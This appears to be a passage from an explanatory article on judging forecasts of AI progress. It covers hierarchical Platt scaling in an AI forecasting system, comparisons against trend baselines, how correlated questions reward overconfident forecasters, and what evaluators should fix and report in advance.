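A separate correction for each type of question would use very few data. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, instead applies partial pooling to the corrections, in a method called hierarchical Platt scaling. It forms part of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), an AI system that searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence along with a probability. All question types share the same a and b, but each type s also has its own offset δₛ:

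σ(a × logit(p) + b + δₛ)

When fitting the curve, Murphy adds a penalty of λ × Σδₛ² to the log loss, with λ = 1. A question type therefore gets a large offset only if it has enough data to justify one. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, the forecaster says 50% for every question of one type, and three-quarters of the events happen. If the penalty applies to the total log loss, the corrected probability is 58% with four questions and 73% with 100.

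The offsets matter most when base rates differ widely. Murphy tested BLF on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. The questions included whether a swimming world record would still stand, which almost always resolves yes, and whether violent events in a country would increase tenfold, which almost always resolves no. A single slope of 0.5 would turn a well-founded 1% into 9%.

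Hierarchical scaling helped a poorly calibrated forecaster much more than a good one. Murphy measured the effect with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)). Higher is better, and always saying 50% scores 50. For a language model that answered without searching but knew market prices and base rates, hierarchical scaling raised the index by 2.7 points, while ordinary Platt scaling changed it by −0.2, which wasn't statistically significant. For the full BLF system, both methods raised the index by 0.4, which also wasn't statistically significant. A later version of the paper, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), also reports no clear gain for the main model.

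Even the larger gain doesn't show that the correction would work in a new period. Murphy tested the curve on each question after fitting it to all the others. But the questions came from only two dates, 26 October and 9 November 2025, so every fit included questions from the same date as the one being tested. A forecaster of AI progress should instead leave out a whole round at a time. Four rounds give only four tests, but these resemble the situation she will face next year.

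### Comparing with a simple trend

Some years are hard for everyone to predict, and comparing a forecaster with a simple baseline corrects for much of this. A natural baseline for AI benchmarks extends the recent trend, with a spread based on the baseline's past errors. Such a baseline can be hard to beat, as individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to outperform similar rules.

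The table gives an invented example, with each year's CRPS averaged over all tasks (lower is better).

| Round | Forecaster | Trend baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Average | 9.0 | 11.25 | −2.25 |

Both the forecaster and the baseline did badly in the second year, and the yearly differences between their scores vary much less than the scores themselves. The differences average 2.25 with a standard error of 0.48, so the 95% interval for the forecaster's advantage runs from 0.7 to 3.8, using the t-distribution for four rounds. If we treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 2.8 and we couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. A short record can therefore sometimes show that a forecaster beats a baseline, even when it can't show that she is calibrated.

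Murphy found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on ForecastBench, while differences between methods accounted for only 2.7%. Comparing methods that answered different questions can therefore mislead. For example, BLF had an overall Brier Index of 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5, but Grok had answered only the October questions. On those, BLF led by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

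Pairing doesn't make the tasks in a round independent. If a forecaster expects faster progress than the trend implies, a year of rapid progress will make her look better on almost every benchmark, and a slow year will make her look worse. The example therefore uses one difference per round.

The later version of Murphy's paper shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on the date. BLF beat a baseline of market prices and historical base rates by 3.4 points overall (p < 0.01), but on questions from prediction markets it scored 0.1 points below the baseline in October and 5.1 points above it in November. The significance test resampled the 791 outcomes as separate events, although they came from 355 distinct questions and two dates. The test provides good evidence that BLF did better on questions like these at those times, but two dates can't establish how much its advantage varies over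 time.

### When gambling tops the ranking

Ranking many forecasters creates a further problem, because correlated questions reward those who forecast as if one view of the year were certain. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with biased coins, and the same calculation applies to AI benchmarks. Suppose a new training method has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the score on each of 25 benchmarks has a two in three chance of passing some threshold, and otherwise the chance is one in three.

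Suppose an honest forecaster says 50% for every benchmark, while one gambler always says 67% and another always says 33%. The honest forecaster has the best expected log score, 0.69 per question against 0.75 for each gambler (lower is better). But in any one year, one of the gamblers has probably bet on the right outcome.

| Record | Chance that the honest forecaster comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 round of 25 benchmarks | 17% |
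| 1 round of 100 benchmarks | 4% |
| 4 rounds of 25 benchmarks | 61% |

Adding more benchmarks makes the ranking worse, because luck on individual questions is then less likely to hide which gambler was right. Adding more rounds improves it, because each gambler will sometimes be wrong. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates.

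The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said they chose answers to maximise their chance of winning, rather than the accuracy of each one. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether language models do anything similar, since the models' forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. But if an organiser tests enough models, some will be too bullish or too bearish by chance, and one of those may well top the ranking.

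### What to fix in advance and what to report

Almost every method here requires the analyst to make choices that could change the result, including the prior, the bet, the baseline, the score and any correction to the forecasts. She should make these choices before the round opens. The forecaster should also publish her original probabilities alongside any corrected ones, so readers can tell whether the correction helped.

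The organiser should fix the groups of tasks to report separately, the version of each benchmark, the elicitation method, and the number of runs behind each score. If a benchmark might close or change before the forecasts about it resolve, the rules should specify how to handle those forecasts.

A report should then give the number of rounds as prominently as the number of outcomes, and use a range of values for ρ. The table shows what such a report might look like for the running example if all ten misses fell in the last year.

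| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Rounds and outcomes | 4 rounds, 100 intervals |
| Hits by round, out of 25 | 25, 25, 25, 15 |
| Hits by group | Coding 47 of 50, science 43 of 50 |
| Direction of misses | 9 results above the interval, 1 below |
| Assumed ρ between hits | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| Effective sample size | 45.5 to 6.5 |
| Estimated coverage from a Beta(7, 3) prior | 0.86 ± 0.05 to 0.78 ± 0.10 |
| E-value against 90% coverage, averaged within rounds | 0.78 |

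A forecaster who reported only "90% coverage on 100 forecasts" would leave out the bad final year and the direction of the misses, both of which someone planning for rapid AI progress would need to know.
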